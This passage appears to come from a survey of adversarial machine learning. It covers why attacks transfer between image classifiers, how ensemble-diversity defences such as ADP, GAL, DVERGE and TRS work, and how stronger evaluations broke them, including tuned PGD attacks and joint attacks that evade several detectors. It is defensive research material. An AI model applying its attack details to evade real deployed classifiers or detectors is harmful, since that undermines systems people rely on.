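where yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1, and φ is any loss that falls as the margin grows. The derivation takes one step. The attacker adds −η yᵢ ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂ to each input, and the product of that vector with yᵢ w is −η ‖w‖₂ cos(w, ŵ). Every input loses the same amount of margin, in proportion to the cosine.

With the exponential loss, φ(z) = e^(−z), and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies a model's loss by e^(η cos), where cos is the cosine between that model's weights and those of the best model, which is the one under attack. At η = 1, the loss grows by a factor of 2.46 for a model with cosine 0.9 and 1.22 for a model with cosine 0.2. Shifting a decision boundary without turning it leaves the cosine at 1, so models that differ only in this way lose as much margin as the one under attack.

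A companion inequality, which holds for models of any kind, limits the difference between two models' error rates on the attacked inputs to the share of those inputs on which they disagree. Members that give the same answers under attack therefore fail on the same inputs. Disagreement on ordinary inputs is only a rough guide to disagreement under attack, but in experiments with small decision trees, the trees that disagreed most with the best tree on ordinary data also tended to be the best at withstanding attacks aimed at that tree.

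These results support switching models after detecting an attack. The theorem covers an ℓ2 attacker who aims at one known model, and the paper explicitly does not guarantee protection against all adaptive attacks. It argues that attacking several diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and may be impossible, and it reports that switching still helped when attackers targeted several decision trees. That argument does not apply to the theorem's linear models, because an attacker who knows their weights can average them and use the formula at the start of this section to calculate the distance needed.

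### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Alignment explains transfer, but not why separately trained models have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst change within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as well as robust ones such as ears and tails. Two networks trained for the same task are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature will mislead both.

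An invented example with two features shows how different models can fail on the same inputs. Let feature A average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let feature B average +0.1 and −0.1 in the same classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow independent normal distributions, A alone gives 84% accuracy, B alone 97.7%, and the two together 98.7%. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40. An attacker can reverse the decision on a typical input by shifting B by 0.2, from one class's average to the other's. Any two learners that fit these data well will have nearly the same weights, and so nearly the same gradient. Leaving out B would remove the weakness but lower accuracy by almost 15 points.

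To find out whether real image collections contain features like B, the team built a training set that looks wrong to a person. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class on to the next.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the new class. For CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
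4. Label the perturbed image with the new class, so that a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learnt nothing useful from them.

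The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learnt from the visible content would learn that dogs belong to the next class along and get ordinary dogs wrong. In a control, the team used an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features, to make the perturbations. Accuracy under the fixed rule fell to 5.8%, and the new network mostly predicted the shifted labels, as expected if it had learnt from what a person can see.

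The team repeated the test on nine broad animal groups from ImageNet and got higher scores, 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% under the fixed rule. These scores are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in those groups. Unless the test set corrects for this, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

A second experiment removed non-robust features instead of isolating them. The team rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network responds to. A new network, given standard training on these images, classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 21.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for a network given the same training on the original images. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

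The evidence for the link to transfer is weaker. The team trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learnt most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial inputs fooled most often, as the account predicts. But five data points can show little more than a correlation, and some architectures may simply resemble the ResNet-50 in several ways at once.

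### Objections to the features account

Among the objections that Ilyas and colleagues report is one from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial inputs that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify from them. These inputs exploit something other than shared features, so non-robust features cannot be the only source of adversarial inputs, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. The finding does not weaken their explanation of transfer, and arguably supports it, because the inputs that a network could not learn from were the ones that failed to transfer.

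Gabriel Goh suggested that the perturbations in the random version may carry a little robust information about the new class, and he showed that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy from this leak alone. The objection is weaker for the fixed-rule version, because its robust features indicate the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad, because it includes a mixture of one robust, useful feature and one fragile, useless one. The team replied that networks trained on such mixtures would not have generalised as theirs did, but conceded that its definitions do not capture the idea exactly.

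The evidence that these features exist is stronger than the evidence about what they are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that they are neither noise nor overfitting, and suggests that people may miss them because human vision is less acute or cannot see fine patterns spread across a whole image. There are also rival explanations of adversarial examples, including superposition, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes.

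### How many directions two models share

If models share fragile features, an attacker should have many ways to fool two of them together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted these ways by using the gradient to find adversarial perturbations at right angles to one another. Under a linear approximation, if a step along the gradient needs only a fraction α of the ℓ2 budget to cross the decision boundary, about 1/α² mutually perpendicular steps that use the full budget also cross it. When α is 1/5, there are about 25 such steps.

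Two fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits shared many of the directions in which changing an image causes errors. On average, 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of the source's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. A defence that blocked one of these directions would leave the attacker many others.

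Convolutional networks shared far fewer adversarial directions, with an average of 15.18 on the source and 2.24 on the target, so the fraction that transferred fell from 56% to 15%. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. Both tests used a budget of 5 in ℓ2 distance, which is very large for these images. Moving a digit a distance of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class was enough to change a logistic-regression model's answer. A smaller budget would give lower counts.

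The same study measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. Pushing an input about a fifth further than needed to fool the first network would therefore usually have fooled the second as well. This fits the earlier digit experiments, in which larger perturbations transferred more often.

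When the second network had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the gap widened only to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this training had mostly caused gradient masking, meaning that it spoiled the gradients an attack follows but barely moved the boundary.

### An attack that needs no model

Models share some weaknesses because of very simple properties of the data. In one experiment, researchers shifted each test image of a 3 or a 7 by an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the wrong class, along the difference between the average images of the two digits. This perturbation requires no model or gradient, yet it reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers tested.

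| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A theorem in the paper shows that the shift must fool a classifier at least some of the time if the classifier's last layer points roughly along the difference between the class averages and its earlier layers preserve that direction. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met these conditions. The convolutional network, which resisted the shift best, did not preserve the direction well enough. On the Android data, the shift changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

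This limits how much linear members can gain from diversity. If every member has margin m and a gradient with cosine c to one common direction, moving an input m/c along that direction defeats all of them, however else they differ. The linear digit classifier had a cosine of 0.55 with the difference between the class averages, so a move of 1.8m along that direction would defeat any number of linear members with the same cosine and margin. The team found no accurate linear classifier for this task that did not lean towards that direction, so just training more of them would not remove the limit.

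### Where transfer fails

Attacks made on one model often transfer to others, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues consider two models that each see a separate, independent subset of the input's features. An attack tailored to one model does not transfer because it leaves the other's features unchanged. An attack made on a third model that sees every feature should still fool both, so an attacker has a reason to train the surrogate model on the whole input.

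The team also built a case in which both models receive the full input. It altered two central pixels in every 3 and every 7, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model cannot use this mark, because neither pixel alone indicates the class. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly.

Before the alteration, attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was as easy to fool as before, but with a different attack. An ordinary gradient attack now fooled only the linear model, and a change to the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

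The artificial mark stopped attacks from transferring between the two models, but an attacker who knew both could still fool them together by applying both changes to the same image. The study did not determine whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

### Which differences should matter

On the features account, ensemble members need to rely on different patterns. Changing the random seed should hardly help, since the data contain the same patterns. A new architecture should help to the extent that it is bad at learning the fragile patterns the other members use. Training members on separate samples from the same source should not help much, because Ilyas and colleagues attribute the patterns to the source and not to any one sample. But in the early digit experiments, training on separate halves of MNIST greatly reduced transfer, which fits this last prediction badly. Networks also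 seem to pick up fragile patterns specific to their own half of the data.

In the gradient account, a member's architecture does not matter in itself. Under an ℓ2 budget, two networks of the same architecture whose gradients are at right angles should make a more robust ensemble than a transformer and a convolutional network whose gradients nearly coincide. Cosine similarity is the right measure for ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks a designer should look for gradients that cancel when averaged. Shrinking the gradients without shrinking the margins also helps, even if all the members are identical.

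The work on shared directions implies that an ensemble is robust only if no single change within the attacker's budget lowers enough of its members' scores at once to fool it. Differences between pairs of members do not guarantee this. Having members read different parts of the input can prevent such a change when the attacker may alter only a few features, but not when the attacker may alter all of them slightly. Members that all see the whole image and classify it well also tend to rely on the same evidence.

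## Training the members of an ensemble to fail differently

Networks that learn the same task from the same pictures tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a designer may have to train for diversity directly. This usually means training the members together and adding a loss term that grows as they become more alike. Four methods of this kind were published between 2019 and 2021. ADP compares the members' outputs, GAL compares their gradients, TRS compares their gradients and also limits the gradients' size, and DVERGE targets the fragile patterns themselves.

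Their developers tested these methods mainly on CIFAR-10, with ensembles of ResNet-20 networks (a small convolutional design) that average their probabilities. Since the members share an architecture, any diversity comes from the training objective and the random seeds. Many of the tests limit ℓ∞ perturbations to 0.01 or 0.02, below the customary 0.031.

### ADP: disagreement about the wrong labels

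Making members disagree about the correct label would cost accuracy. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore encourage disagreement only about the wrong ones. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting or ADP, does the following for each training image:

1. Take each member's list of probabilities and remove the entry for the correct label.
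2. Rescale what remains to an ℓ2 length of 1.
3. Compute V, the volume of the box that these vectors span. V is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide.

With two members whose rescaled vectors have cosine similarity ρ, V² = 1 − ρ². The training loss is

Σₖ Lₖ − α · H(f̄) − β · log V²

where Lₖ is member k's ordinary loss and f̄ is the average of the members' probabilities. H is the entropy, which is high when f̄ spreads its probability over many labels. The main experiments set α = 2 and β = 0.5.

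The volume term does nothing without the entropy term. Pang and colleagues prove that the members would then put all their probability on the correct label, which leaves nothing to diversify. With both terms, K members and L classes, the best probability p for the correct label satisfies

1/p = (α/K) · ln( p(L − 1) / (1 − p) )

For three members and ten classes, p is about 0.59. Each member divides the remaining probability equally among three wrong labels that no other member uses, giving each label about 0.14. For a picture of a dog, the wrong labels might be car, frog and ship for one member, plane, truck and cat for another, and bird, deer and horse for the third.

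The loss is meant to stop an attack that pushes one member towards "cat" from pushing the others there too, but it constrains only their outputs on training images, not their gradients. A single change to the dog picture could still lower the probability of "dog" in all three members, and the ensemble misclassifies the picture once any wrong label has a higher average probability than "dog".

The reported gains in robustness appeared to have almost no drawbacks. For a three-member ensemble under a white-box attack at ε = 0.01, robust accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The error rate on unaltered images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate on its own. Training took about 10% longer.

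### How 48.4% became zero

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded the trained ensemble and attacked it again at the same budget. Most of the drop in accuracy came from changing settings that any evaluator can change.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble, ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as first tested, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48.4% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
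| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε, so an attack that starts from the original picture reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way. PGD starts from a random point, so about half of the pixels begin more than ε from the edge the attack pushes them towards and cannot reach it. This may explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, PGD often did worse in the first evaluation than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original picture. Tripling the step size lifts this limit, and that change alone removed almost half of the reported robustness.

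The first evaluation also used many attacks, which made it look thorough. Three of them (PGD, a version without a random start, and a version with momentum) are so similar that if one gets stuck, the others probably will too. The Brendel & Bethge attack instead starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It could therefore find adversarial inputs where PGD had got stuck.

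In the original figures, the ADP ensemble scored 31.0% and an adversarially trained ensemble 27.8% at ε = 0.02 under the iterative attack without a random start. This was a warning sign, because it would be surprising if a method that never trains on adversarial inputs really did better than one that does.

A later test suggests that ADP also masks gradients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-member ADP ensemble in *DVERGE* and attacked it at ε = 0.02. The ensemble classified 4.9% of pictures correctly under a white-box attack but only 0.4% under attacks transferred from other models. A white-box attacker can also submit the transferred inputs, so the gradient search must have been failing.

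### GAL: gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work on the gradients directly. Their loss for N members is

(1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ · log Σ exp( cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lⱼ) )

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input, and the second sum runs over all pairs of members. This second term, the gradient alignment loss or GAL, is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine in the ensemble. Training reduces it, so the most closely aligned pair receives the most pressure to separate.

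Kariyappa and Qureshi had to replace the usual activation function, ReLU, because it outputs zero for all negative values and so fills the input gradient with zeros, which makes the cosine hard to train. They used a "leaky" version that keeps a small slope for negative values. They also had to train on noisy copies of each picture, so that the gradients would differ around the picture as well as at it.

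The members' gradients can point only so far apart. In the linear example, the average of k unit gradients has squared length (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. This cannot be negative, so if all the cosines are equal, they can be no lower than −0.5 for three members or −0.25 for five. At that limit the average gradient is zero, and a joint attack that starts exactly at the original picture has no direction to follow, even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away. A very low cosine may therefore indicate masking as well as diversity.

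Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only black-box attacks. Their attacker knew the architecture and the training data, and used an ensemble of five networks as the surrogate. Under the most effective of five attacks at ε = 0.03, an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20s had 8.6% robust accuracy and the GAL ensemble had 50.0%. GAL training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

Another ensemble combined four different convolutional designs. Its accuracy under the most effective attack was 10.6% without GAL, scarcely more than that of the five identical ResNet-20s, and 42.4% with GAL. This is a hard test of architectural diversity because the surrogate contained the same mixture of designs, but it may still be realistic, since an attacker who can guess one architecture may be able to guess several.

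Training on adversarial inputs from a separate, fixed network worked better than GAL. The ResNet-20 ensemble scored 65.9% with that method alone and 71.3% with GAL added.

The white-box figures come from Yang and colleagues, who trained their own GAL ensembles. An ensemble of three models had 9.3% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0% at ε = 0.03. More than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three models, which is enough to make the majority vote wrong. Black-box accuracy was also lower than first reported. An ensemble of five models had 33.3% accuracy at ε = 0.03 when an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 transferred adversarial versions of it correctly.

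### DVERGE: separating the fragile patterns

A gradient describes a member's weakness at a single point. Yang and colleagues instead build pictures that contain the fragile patterns one member relies on, and teach the other members to ignore them. The method starts from an ordinarily trained ensemble and repeats these steps:

1. Pick two training pictures at random, for example a dog and a ship.
2. For each member, alter the ship within a budget until one of that member's layers responds to it much as it does to the dog.
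3. Train every other member to label the altered ship "ship".

If x′ⱼ is the picture altered against member j, and y is its correct label, member i minimises

Σ L( fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y ), summed over all j other than i

The altered picture still looks like a ship to a person, and only member j's fragile patterns suggest a dog. The construction comes from the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features, but with the labels reversed. Ordinary adversarial training pushes a model to give up its fragile patterns. In DVERGE, a member may keep fragile patterns as long as the other members rely on different ones, so it should lose less accuracy than it would under adversarial training.

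DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. At ε = 0.03, attacks made on one member of a three-member ensemble fooled another only 3–6% of the time, compared with 60–70% for ADP. A designer who looked only at these rates would expect a strong defence, because an attack on one member would fool each of the other two on at most 6% of pictures, and so a majority vote would be wrong on at most 12%.

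When Yang and colleagues attacked all three members together at the same budget, the ensemble correctly classified 2.2% of the inputs. Part of this gap may come from averaging, because one member that is confidently wrong can outweigh two that are correct but less confident. Still, as with the transformer and the BiT, low transfer between members did not stop a joint attack.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raised white-box accuracy from 37.4% to 56.5% at ε = 0.01, and from 2.2% to 10.7% at ε = 0.03. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so these tests avoid the main mistake of the ADP evaluation. However, they used only PGD, and reducing ADP's accuracy from 7% to zero took a different kind of attack.

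A change in training can improve an ensemble's protection against black-box attackers while weakening it against white-box attackers. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on alterations to the training images from 0.05 to 0.07 for an eight-member ensemble, black-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 rose from 63.6% to 71.3%, but white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell from 57.9% to 52.4%. With five members, the higher limit left two of them so alike that 79% of attacks transferred from one to the other. Yang and colleagues do not explain this.

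Some of DVERGE's benefit comes from making individual members more robust rather than more diverse. When DVERGE matched only the early layers of the networks, each member became harder to fool on its own, although attacks transferred between members more than when it matched later layers. The early-layer ensembles were still more robust than the later-layer ones under both black-box and white-box attacks.

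### TRS: bounds on transfer

Two models can have almost the same weaknesses even when their loss gradients have low cosine similarity at the training pictures. *TRS* (2021), which introduces the Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble, illustrates this with two jagged decision boundaries that run close together but cross at right angles nearly everywhere. A small step past one boundary usually crosses the other as well. To rule this out, the models must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes. A model is β-smooth if moving the input an ℓ2 distance d changes the gradient of its loss by at most βd, so a lower β means a smoother model.

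The theory bounds T, the probability that two models F and G both classify an input correctly before a targeted attack and both give the attacker's label after it. The upper bound is

T ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² )

It holds when the ℓ2 budget ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The ξ terms are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack, and B is the largest gradient length. S_max is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input.

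The square root, √((1 + S)/2), is the cosine of the angle between either gradient and the direction that bisects them, which serves both attacks equally well. No direction can have a higher cosine with both gradients. For gradients at right angles, this cosine is 0.71, the reciprocal of the 1.41 found earlier for two linear members.

The formula also shows how little orthogonal gradients contribute. When S_max falls from 1 to 0, the bracket falls from 2 to 1.71. Shrinking all the gradients by 15% without changing their directions has the same effect on that part of the bound.

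If the attack fails on F with probability a, the lower bound is

T ≥ (1 − a) − (η_F + η_G) − (ε(1 + a) + c_F(1 − a))/(c_G + ε) − (ε(1 − a)/(c_G + ε)) · √(2 − 2S_min)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on unaltered inputs, and S_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients. The terms c_F and c_G depend on each model's losses, gradient size and smoothness. The last square root is the straight-line distance between two unit vectors with cosine S_min. It shrinks to zero as the gradients align, which raises the guaranteed minimum transfer.

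The lower bound is loose. It is zero or less for a model and an exact copy of it, even though every successful attack transfers between them, because c_F takes the largest value over all inputs and c_G the smallest. The two bounds are more useful for showing whether each quantity raises or lowers transfer than for predicting the transfer rate.

For each pair of members, the training method adds

λₐ · |cos(∇ℓ_F, ∇ℓ_G)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ r of ( ‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖₂ )

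The absolute value pushes the members' gradients towards right angles, since opposite gradients would mean that the members contradict each other. The second term flattens the loss at the steepest point near each training picture. Flattening it only at the picture itself gave 15.7% robust accuracy under a white-box attack at ε = 0.01, compared with 50.5% for flattening it at the steepest point.

TRS trained all four kinds of ensemble with three members each. The black-box attacker in the table below used ordinary ensembles as surrogates, and the white-box attacker ran 1,000 steps of PGD.

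| Method | Unaltered | Black-box, ε = 0.01 | Black-box, ε = 0.02 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 20.7% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 58.9% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 50.2% | 14.5% |

The team had an interest in beating the other three methods, but its figures for DVERGE are close to those from Yang and colleagues, who developed DVERGE and reported 83.2% under black-box attack and 37.4% under white-box attack at ε = 0.01. The TRS figures come only from that method's own developers, so they have no such check.

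Most of the white-box robustness of TRS comes from training for smoothness, which makes each member harder to fool and could be done with a single model. Diversity adds a few points. In an ablation that removed one term at a time, training for low gradient similarity alone gave 0.0% robust accuracy under a white-box attack at ε = 0.02, smoothness alone gave 13.8%, and both together gave about 15%. On MNIST at ε = 0.15, the figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%.

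### Smoother members share more of their failures

*LOTOS* (2024), which introduces a later method for training ensembles, reports that making members smoother increases each one's robustness but also causes attacks to transfer between them more often.

There are two likely reasons. Smoothing removes sharp local features of the loss surface, so an attack on one member is less likely to exploit a quirk unique to that member, as with the regularised surrogates that Demontis and colleagues tested. A smooth member also needs a larger change to its input before it fails, and larger changes transfer more often. In the TRS lower bound, a lower β likewise raises the guaranteed minimum transfer between two models with similar gradients.

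A higher transfer rate does not necessarily make the ensemble weaker, since the rate is measured only over attacks that have already fooled one member. Suppose an attack fools the first of two members on 90% of pictures, and 40% of those successful attacks also fool the second. Both members then fail on 36% of pictures. If smoothing lowers the first member's failure rate to 50% and raises the transfer rate to 60%, both fail on only 30%. If the transfer rate rises to 60% but the first member's failure rate falls only to 70%, both fail on 42%, and the ensemble is easier to attack even though each member is harder to fool. A designer who smooths the members should therefore measure how often they fail together, as well as the transfer rate.

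### Why diverse gradients are not enough

A decomposition presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025 splits an ensemble's loss on an attacked input into the members' average loss, the diversity of their predictions, the diversity of their gradients, and a cross term that links the two kinds of diversity.

A version for squared loss starts from the identity that Yao, Zhang and colleagues used to analyse attacks made on several surrogates. Let member j output fⱼ(x), let f̄ be the average output, and let y be the correct value. For any perturbation δ,

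(f̄(x + δ) − y)² = average of (fⱼ(x + δ) − y)² − average of (fⱼ(x + δ) − f̄(x + δ))²

If δ is small, a linear approximation gives

fⱼ(x + δ) − f̄(x + δ) ≈ aⱼ + bⱼ

where aⱼ = fⱼ(x) − f̄(x) is how far member j's output is from the average before the attack, and bⱼ = δ · (∇fⱼ − ∇f̄) is how differently the attack moves it. Squaring and averaging gives

average of aⱼ² + average of bⱼ² + 2 × average of aⱼbⱼ

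The first of these terms measures the diversity of predictions, the second measures the diversity of gradients, and the third is the cross term, which can be negative and cancel the other two. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members output 1.0 and 0.6. An attack lowers these outputs by 0.9 and 0.5, so both become 0.1. The first two terms are 0.04 each, but the cross term is −0.08, which cancels them. Both members now make the same error, so averaging their outputs does not reduce it.

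GAL addresses only the gradient term, and ADP only some of the diversity in predictions on unaltered pictures. The method that accompanies the decomposition instead trains the members to make orthogonal predictions on attacked inputs, which affects both the gradient and cross terms. This is closer to what an ensemble needs, because the attacker chooses the input on which the members have to differ. The analysis still relies on a linear approximation. Its diversity term, like any other, is subtracted from the members' average loss, so an ensemble whose members become more diverse but individually weaker may be no better off.

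### What diversity buys, and at what price

The protection that diversity training gives depends mostly on what the attacker knows. Yang and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge at ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget. The first used ordinary ensembles as surrogates, the second trained surrogates with the same defence, and the third knew all the members' parameters.

| Ensemble | Black-box, ordinary surrogates | Black-box, surrogates with the same defence | White-box |
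|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 3 members | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |

An ordinary three-member ensemble retains no accuracy in either the first or the last of these tests, so GAL and DVERGE do protect against an attacker who trains ordinary surrogates. Both methods lose at least half of that protection once the attacker knows which one the defender used, even though the parameters remain secret. The published black-box tests of TRS used only ordinary surrogates, so its accuracy of 65.8% at ε = 0.03 may also fall against an attacker who knows the defender used TRS.

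Diversity training at this budget delays failure more than it prevents it when the attacker knows all the members. An adversarially trained ensemble of three ResNet-20s, with no diversity term, kept 48.2% accuracy in the same white-box test. GAL and DVERGE do better at ε = 0.01, but adversarial training was still far ahead, at 69.1% against 37.4% for three-member DVERGE.

Diversity training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs less than adversarial training does. In the same experiments, that accuracy was 93.9% for an ordinary three-member ensemble, 91.3% for DVERGE, 88.3% for GAL and 77.2% for adversarial training. The higher starting accuracy helps against a weak black-box attacker. With eight members and ordinary surrogates, DVERGE kept 85.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01, compared with 78.2% for adversarial training. The two were almost level at ε = 0.02, and DVERGE was ten points behind by ε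 = 0.03.

Training the members to fail differently can take nearly as long as adversarial training. On one graphics card, Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s in 1 hour with ordinary training, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. TRS is slower still. Its developers measured 1,292 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 350 for DVERGE and 33 for ADP.

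DVERGE is therefore a reasonable choice when ordinary accuracy matters most, the expected changes to the input are small, and the attacker can see neither the parameters nor the training method. If any of these conditions is in doubt, adversarial training gives more protection for about the same computation, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs.

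## Combining several weak defences

A designer can also build an ensemble from existing defences that each stop only some attacks. If they miss different attacks, one may catch what another lets through. Researchers have tried this with image filters, specialised classifiers, detectors and dozens of image transformations. Their first results were often impressive, but most of the gain disappeared when someone attacked the whole combination.

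### Filters, specialists and detectors

He and colleagues attacked three such combinations. For each one, they took 100 random test images, dropped any that the classifier got wrong, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would defeat the whole system. The more this change exceeds the one needed to fool an undefended classifier, the more protection the combination adds.

Feature squeezing uses the rejection rule described earlier with two simplified copies of each picture. One copy has fewer colour levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. A median filter produces the other by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. Its developers, Xu, Evans and Qi, chose the two simplifications to cover different kinds of attack. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, their detector was right on 99.74% of a test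 set in which half the images were adversarial.

Warren He and colleagues defeated the defence on every image. Rounding the colours leaves no useful gradient, so they left that step out of the gradient calculation and checked during the search whether the rounded image was also adversarial. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion of the successful adversarial images.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
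|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attacking the combination took 23% more distortion than attacking colour reduction alone. He et al. call the resulting distortion very small, but this understates it, since a shift of 4 was enough to halve the accuracy of some digit classifiers in the experiments on class averages.

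On CIFAR-10, the combination is probably at least as strong as colour reduction alone, although it appears weaker. A picture that passes the comparison gets similar probabilities in all three versions, so it will normally also fool the classifier after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

Abbasi and Gagné's "specialists+1" ensemble combines a general digit classifier with twenty specialists. For each digit, one specialist learns only the digits that attacks most often confuse it with, and another learns all the rest. The system accepts an answer with full confidence when the generalist and every specialist that covers that digit agree on it. Each pair of specialists divides the ten digits between them, so exactly one of each pair covers any given digit. To get a wrong digit accepted with full confidence, an attacker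 therefore has to make ten specialists and the generalist all choose it.

The joint search managed this for every image, with an average distortion of 2.50, or 81% more than for an undefended network. The real gain is probably smaller, because the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen digit, while any wrong answer seems to have counted as a success against the undefended network. When the target was a digit that attacks commonly produce, the average distortion was only 1.86. In the linear example, eleven members with gradients at right angles would have multiplied the distance by 3.3. An increase of 81% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between the members' gradients.

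The third combination joined three detectors that separate teams had designed. Gong's detector is a second network that learns to tell original pictures from adversarial ones. Metzen's does the same using the activations of the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's estimates how typical the last hidden layer's activations are. The system rejects a picture if any detector flags it.

To attack all three together, He and colleagues turned rejection into one more class. If Fᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for class i, and Dⱼ(x) is positive when detector j flags the picture, the score for "rejected" is

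(1 + maxⱼ Dⱼ(x)) · maxᵢ Fᵢ(x)

If any detector flags the picture, this score exceeds all the others, so an ordinary search for some other wrong label will avoid all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the required ℓ2 distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see.

The team also attacked each detector separately and counted how often the resulting images evaded the other two.

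| Images made to evade | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to either of the other two, since it misses at least 92% of the images that evade them. Images made to evade Feinman's detector seldom evade the others, probably because it is the easiest to evade, so an attack on it stops after a smaller change to the image.

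He et al. suggest that the combination adds so little because adversarial images that fool one detector often fool the others. That explanation fits Feinman's detector, but Gong's and Metzen's each catch about half of the images that evade the other. The combination does help against an attacker who targets only one detector. Such an attacker would get past all three at most 51% of the time. Against an attacker who searched for images that evade all three at once, it added only 0.07 to the distortion.

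### Error-correcting codes and mixed precision

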